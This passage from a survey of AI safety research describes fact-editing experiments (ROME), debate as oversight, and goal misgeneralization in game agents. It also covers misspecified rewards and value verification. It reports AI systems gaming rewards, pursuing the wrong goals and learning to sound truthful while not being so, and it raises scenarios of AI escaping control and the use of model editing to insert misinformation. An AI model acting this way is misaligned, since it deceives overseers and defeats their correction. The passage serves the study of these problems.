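Steinhardt then made his own predictions and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He was close on both benchmarks. The MATH result by June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. He judged that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had done about as well as he had, and that AI experts in a separate tournament looked better than its "superforecasters", generalists with strong records. Hypermind came last, and its MMLU forecast was far too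 low for a second year. He noted that two questions were a weak test of his own skill.

It is still easy to underestimate AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed mid-January predictions about the year's AI progress. By early March, the prediction of how long a software task AI could handle already seemed clearly too conservative.

### Steinhardt's view of the risks, and Transluce

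Steinhardt treats misuse and misalignment as connected dangers. In *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* (2023), he discussed AI systems that come to seek power and resources, and how human misuse can make that problem worse. Ten days later, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, he described four possible catastrophes, including a cyberattack by self-replicating AI and the release of an engineered pathogen. He thought each was unlikely but that together they deserved attention.

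In October 2024, Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a nonprofit that builds open tools for understanding AI systems. He is its chief executive and remains an associate professor at Berkeley, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*. One early tool shows which of a model's neurons (its basic computing units) are active. A reader commenting on Transluce's launch letter described asking a Llama model how many r's are in "berry". The model answered zero, and the tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

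Transluce now concentrates on using AI to oversee AI. Schwettmann (2025) described training "investigator" agents to search for situations in which another system fails (*Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). Another tool, Docent, turns a vague description of bad behaviour into specific criteria for checking an agent's records. The two founders study behaviours including reward hacking, the problem in the traffic simulation (MATS, *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*). Transluce asks for donations partly so that it can put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it (*Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*).

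### David Bau and where a model keeps a fact

David Bau's lab at Northeastern University also changes the internals of models, and has tested the results on thousands of facts. Bau received part of the 2022 awards for interpretability. Open Philanthropy added $562,128 over two years in November 2022 and $1,095,017 over another two years in May 2024. In September 2023 it gave $116,072 to fund a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

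The lab's best-known result is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues, who acknowledged an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy and funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The paper first appeared in February 2022, two months before Open Philanthropy's awards, so the grant may have supported its later stages more than the original idea.

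The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". It processes text in layers, and at each layer it keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each word or word fragment. Within a layer, attention moves information between words, and then a component called an MLP works on each word separately. Meng and colleagues looked for the states that carry the fact about the Space Needle by running the model three times.

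1. They ran the sentence normally and saved every state.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put back one saved state, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They did this for each state in turn.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name.

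### Rewriting a fact

If that is right, then changing one of these MLPs should change the fact. Meng and colleagues treated one of its weight matrices, W, as a memory that turns a key, standing for the subject, into a value, standing for what the model knows about it. They found the key k for "Space Needle" by averaging the model's activity over a set of short texts that end with the name. Then they searched for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing its idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W with

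Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, and the group estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the memory now returns the new value. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀq. This is small when q has little in common with k, and C helps limit it for keys that are common in ordinary text. The change to the matrix is called "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

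Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements. In the table, an edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The last column shows how often the model still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Similar subjects unharmed |
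|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary retraining of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Retraining with a limit on changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After being edited to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not start describing another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor. However, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Human readers found the edited model's writing somewhat less fluent than that of a model retrained with limits.

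### Does finding a fact help to change it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers where tracing finds it, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers.

Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better at layers where tracing showed a stronger effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the range of layers usually edited, yet ROME could still overwrite them. The researchers also tried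 erasing and strengthening facts, but even in the most favourable variant, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Their tentative explanation is that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. This fits fairly well with Meng and colleagues' earlier guess that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. But Meng and colleagues had also taken the success of their edits at the traced layers as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts, and Hase's results weaken that argument. The tracing may still correctly locate the information, and it did help identify the last piece of the subject's name as the best place to edit.

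Hase's team thanked Bau and Meng for discussing the work with them. The closest to a published reply is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a paper from Bau's lab on a model with a different design. In it, the lab concedes the practical point, citing Hase's finding as a further reason to test edits layer by layer instead of relying on tracing. The finding suggests that interpretability could reveal a dangerous objective without showing engineers the best place to remove it.

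Meng, Bau and their co-authors wrote that explaining how language models are organised inside could make them more transparent and save energy when correcting their mistakes, but that the technique for correcting mistakes could also be used to insert misinformation. They advised against relying on language models for facts in critical settings. Bau has since led the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that lets researchers elsewhere study the insides of large models without running the models themselves. The two-year grant of May 2024 should have ended around mid-2026.

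### Samuel Bowman and debate

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) studied how a person might catch a model's mistakes by listening to two experts argue, rather than by examining the model's internals, as in interpretability research. Bowman received a share of the 2022 awards for work on human feedback. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy also gave $40,000 over three years through BERI for a dataset and methods for alignment research. It updated the amount in April 2024.

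In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed that if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, an opponent who knows as much as the liar should help an outsider find the truth. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The study matches the purpose of Bowman's award, but that does not show that the award paid for it.

The 19 participants included 12 members of NYU's undergraduate debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a difficult question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story that the software had verified. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, then either asked for another round or stopped. The group compared debate with what it called consultancy, in which the judge talked to one adviser who had a 50% chance of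 having to defend the wrong answer.

Judges competed on a leaderboard for the highest average score, where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the correct answer scores −0.32 before the penalty, and one who assigns 83% scores −0.27. At that level, another round has to raise the judge's confidence by about three percentage points to make up for its penalty. A judge who assigned 50% at the start would score −1.

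| Who argued | Sessions | Judges correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Two AI debaters (GPT-4) | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| One AI adviser (GPT-4) | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate was clearly better. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, and a dishonest adviser had withheld the key evidence in about half of the judges' mistakes with human advisers. Debates were also about a third shorter. The judges' mistakes in debates seem easier to fix, because in a quarter of them the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut the opening statements.

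Debate did not help when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues inferred that debate works better as the debaters become more skilled, while a single adviser becomes more dangerous. That would be very useful if true, because most oversight methods will probably get harder to apply as AI improves. But the evidence is thin, because it compares only two levels of skill and the results for AI debates did not differ significantly from those for human debates.

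The main human result is also open to some doubt. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the group added the single-adviser condition in June 2023, four months after the debates began. Two earlier studies with at most two turns of debate had found no significant benefit. The judges' only disadvantage was a lack of information, whereas a person supervising a much more capable AI might also be unable to follow its reasoning. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters had made arguments so long and tangled that their opponents could not point to the error. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in debates about short stories.

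Bowman summarizes his case for taking AI risk seriously in the paper's introduction. He and his co-authors expected language models to help answer questions that no human supervisor could answer alone. Supervisors would then find it harder to spot subtle errors and selective evidence, and training on human approval could teach a model to sound truthful when it isn't. Inadequate feedback of this kind is the first danger listed in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and it can arise even if the model has no hidden plan.

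Bowman now works on safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU. According to his own page, he led the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022–24, but when NYU announced a $25,000 gift from Microsoft in July 2026, it named him as one of the group's three leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren. Most likely, He He and Ren run the group, and NYU still lists Bowman because he formally holds his post there. The group may not need a single head, since it describes itself as a set of researchers who work closely with several other groups at the university, and it directs visitors to their individual pages for publications and funding.

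## Krueger, Hadfield-Menell and Niekum on AI systems that pursue the wrong objective

The traffic agent in Steinhardt's experiment stopped a car on the ramp because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. David Krueger, who trained under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and joined the University of Cambridge in 2021, co-wrote the paper that first demonstrated this in experiments.

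In April 2021 Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Krueger, giving $250,000 over four years to Cambridge in America, the university's American fundraising arm, for his research on machine learning. At $62,500 a year, the grant would have covered only a small part of the cost of students and computers. Two months earlier the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor, had given him $200,000 for computing alone. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has the same grantmakers, explains that the lab had fewer than two graphics processors per member and none of the best ones. The grantmakers also hoped that a professor's lab would train a steady supply of safety researchers.

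Open Philanthropy later supported Krueger's work through other channels. It gave BERI $40,000 in April 2022 to work with him, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration*, and had raised this to $140,050 by August 2023. It also gave Usman Anwar £5,000, about $6,526, for research with Krueger. Including the earlier funding, these grants total just under $400,000. Krueger's share of the 2022 awards, which had a $1 million limit, may have been larger than that total.

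### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

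An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it anyway, because the coin lies in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an imaginary agent that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than the imaginary one, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

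The agent might have learned to move right, or to head for the wall behind the coin. To find out which, the group let the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different wrong goals.

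Langosco and colleagues found similar mistakes in other games.

| Game | What earned the reward | Change after training | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese, always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with shapes | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with few keys available | Plenty of keys, few chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

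The second maze is a weaker example than the others because the reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

When the group put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. But the maze agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. Designers also have to know what to vary, which is easy when the only candidates are a coin and a wall but much harder for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

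Krueger joined after the first version of the paper, so he did not originate the coin experiment. He suggested a formal definition of the problem and an experiment on how far the cheese has to move. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco proposed the project, and Lee Sharkey devised the CoinRun demonstration. A programme called AI Safety Camp had brought the team together. The paper acknowledges funding from the camp and from Open Philanthropy but does not identify the grant.

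The definition of goal misgeneralization compares the probability of a system's recorded actions if it is pursuing some goal with their probability if it only follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in a new setting and the first probability is higher on average. On a small grid, this method assigned a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to a system that kept going to the goal's old position, and 6.7% to one that moved at random when it started in an unfamiliar place. The calculation requires a list of every goal the system might have, so it is impractical for large systems.

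### Krueger's case for a ban

While at Cambridge, Krueger wrote in a profile for the Future of Life Institute that technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" role in dealing with advanced AI, which he saw as a problem of global coordination. In 2023 he initiated the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was also a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute.

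Krueger's views on AI risk are among the strongest of any professor Open Philanthropy has funded. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) expected AI to surpass people at everything in roughly five years unless something changed, and thought human extinction "could be more likely than not". He called for an international ban on developing more powerful systems, and argued that other measures could lower the risk but not to an acceptable level. Bengio, by contrast, has put much of his hope in a technical solution.

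Krueger thinks extinction could come quickly, through an AI system that escapes control, or slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Kulveit and others, explains how the slow version could happen. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, each company or state has a reason to rely on it more, and people may lose their influence even if no AI system seizes power or is hostile. Kulveit, Krueger and their co-authors thought preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research.

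*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people are losing power. This is fair, because a society in which most people have lost their income might be too unstable to keep building chips and data centres. However, the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on any single large advance. If existing systems can already replace many workers and officials, a halt in progress would slow the process but not necessarily reverse it.

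In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to turn the public against the race to build superintelligence. He announced it in *AI is not inevitable*, where he wrote that the barriers to stopping were "political, not technical". He paid for it himself at first. Manifund's *Evitable* lists several funders he hoped would contribute, but Open Philanthropy is not one of them. In a 2026 radio interview with Morning Answer Chicago, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "an insane thing no one should be doing".

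Krueger left Cambridge for Montreal in 2024, before his first four-year grant ended. He is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, a core member of Mila, Bengio's old institute, and holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. He is on leave for 2026 to campaign and is not taking new students. Funders who hoped his lab would produce a steady supply of researchers will have to wait, though he may now have more influence on the public than he would have had on a few doctoral students.

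### Hadfield-Menell and objectives that leave something out

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of "The Off-Switch Game", now runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. He received a share of the 2022 awards, and in September 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $30,000 over three years through BERI for his group. It mentioned earlier support in March 2024, but not the amount or the recipient. That support may have been an addition to his 2022 award, because Open Philanthropy also revised the total for those awards that month.

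Hadfield-Menell's main theoretical result on badly chosen objectives dates from his time at Berkeley. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examined what happens when a person cares about several things but tells a machine about only some of them. They listed "OpenPhil" among their funders, along with American science and military agencies.

Suppose a person cares about two things, a and b, and her utility is ln a + ln b. The two compete for the same resources, so a + b = 10. She builds a robot and rewards it only for a.

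| a (the robot's reward) | b | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts at the top of the table is very useful at first. Anyone who tested it only up to the second row would conclude that rewarding a was a good idea. After that, the robot's reward keeps rising while her utility falls. Near the end, the robot gives up nine-tenths of the remaining b for a tiny gain in a, and each such trade lowers her utility by about 2.3.

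Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens for any incomplete reward under two conditions. First, the states that are both possible and at least as good as any chosen level must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If her utility were simply a + b, this condition would fail, and the robot's trades would cost her nothing. Second, at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough. If a law kept b from dropping below 1, her utility would never go below 2.20. (The theorem fits the example exactly if a and b are measured on a logarithmic scale, so that they can fall without limit.)

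The result applies whatever method the robot uses, but only in the long run. It does not show how soon the damage starts, or whether a real system would ever optimize far enough to cause it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers reward advertising revenue and engagement quality, but leave out content diversity and community well-being, which are harder to measure. In the model, users benefit at first and lose later, whichever two of these four attributes the designers reward.

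### Two remedies and what they require

One remedy is a robot that leaves everything outside its reward unchanged. If it starts with a = 3, b = 5 and two units of unused resources, it can raise a to 5 without changing b, and the human's utility rises from 2.71 to 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admitted that this is hard to build, because the robot must avoid disturbing many things, most of them unknown.

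The other is to keep changing the reward. At regular intervals, the person works out which things matter most to her at the moment and rewards only those. For each one, she compares how much a little more of it would add to her utility with how much of the shared resources it would use:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the thing, U is her utility and C measures resource use. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At (9, 1) they are 0.11 and 1, so she should reward b until the sensitivities are equal at (5, 5).

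This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to react and does not waste resources. If the robot is wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The robot must also let her change its reward, the problem Hadfield-Menell had studied in the off-switch game. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but the requirements of both must be met.

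A reward that covers everything that matters can still fail if its weights are slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns a reward of M, but the designers also give M/20 for being at an intermediate step. After each success, the system has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it earns a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. The agent that hoarded keys made a similar mistake, although its reward was correct.

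### The MIT group's recent work

Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group has since moved toward testing language models and toward policy. The 2025 papers it lists include an index of AI agents and a study of how companies' choices affect the abuse of deepfake video. In another, the group argues for testing models by tampering with them, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. Hadfield-Menell and Krueger also wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with Stephen Casper, a member of the group, warning that governments could neglect serious risks by demanding too much evidence before they regulate.

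Hadfield-Menell's statements about risk are milder than those of Krueger, who wants to stop the most powerful AI systems from being developed. In the 2021 paper, Hadfield-Menell and Zhuang wrote that badly specified rewards do more harm as AI systems become more capable, and gave clickbait and misinformation as current examples. In 2026 Hadfield-Menell described his group's goal as "safe, beneficial, and trustworthy deployment" of AI.

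### Niekum and rewards learned from rankings

Scott Niekum, then at the University of Texas at Austin and later at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied how a machine could work out the reward for itself. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any grant to him, and he is not on any version of the 2022 awards list. He is included with Krueger and Hadfield-Menell because of his research subject.

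A machine can try to infer what people want by watching them, but the usual methods assume that the people are doing the task well, so a machine that learns from poor demonstrations will perform poorly too. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) avoided this by ranking the demonstrations. Niekum was the senior author, and the paper lists the National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office as supporters of his lab.

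For most of the Atari games they tested, the method worked as follows.

1. Record 12 games by a partly trained player and rank them from worst to best.
2. Cut thousands of pairs of short clips from these games, with the score hidden. Train a neural network to give each frame a reward, so that the clip from the better game gets the higher total.
3. Train a new player to maximize the learned reward.

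If R(w) is the total for the clip from the worse game and R(b) the total for the clip from the better one, training minimizes the following loss, summed over all the pairs:

L = −Σ ln [ exp R(b) / (exp R(w) + exp R(b)) ]

The fraction is the network's estimated probability that b is better. If the totals are 2 for w and 3 for b, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Rankings also rule out a reward of zero for everything, which would make any behaviour look perfect.

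The table compares the new player, T-REX, with the best of the 12 recorded games and with BCO, a method that imitates demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
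| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It outperformed the demonstrator in five games even when the demonstrations were ranked by paid online workers, who ordered only 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly.

A high score did not always mean that the system had learned the right objective. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the real score poorly, but the agent found a trick, absent from the demonstrations, for making an enemy jump off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games with no clear winner. The system had inferred the wrong objective from correct rankings, and the improved score alone would not have revealed this.

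### A driving test for values

Niekum and his colleagues then asked how a person could check a finished system. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) sought a short set of questions, like a driving test, that any robot with the right values would pass and any other would fail. They counted a robot as aligned if everything it might choose to do is a best choice by the person's standards.

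The robot's reward numbers don't have to match the tester's. If she gives a delivery 1 point and a broken vase −10, a robot that uses 2 and −20 will behave identically. A robot that gives both zero should fail the test, because even if it happens to avoid the vases, it has no reason to. Brown, Schneider and their co-authors proved that a short, exact test exists if the robot always acts on its own reward and judges situations by the same features as the tester. The tester can ask about its reward or about which of two courses of action it prefers. If she can only see which actions it takes, exact verification is impossible in general. But if she can design the setting, two carefully built environments are enough to cover infinitely many others.

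These assumptions are hard to meet for a modern language model, because nobody fully knows its features. The test also relies on truthful answers, so it would not catch a system that had learned to give the expected answers. The paper is about robots in "complex, risky tasks" and does not discuss human extinction.

Daniel Brown, first author on both papers, later became a professor at the University of Utah. Open Philanthropy gave the university $140,000 for his research on verifying how far an AI system shares human values, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research*. The research continues work he began with Niekum, who is not named as a recipient of the grant.
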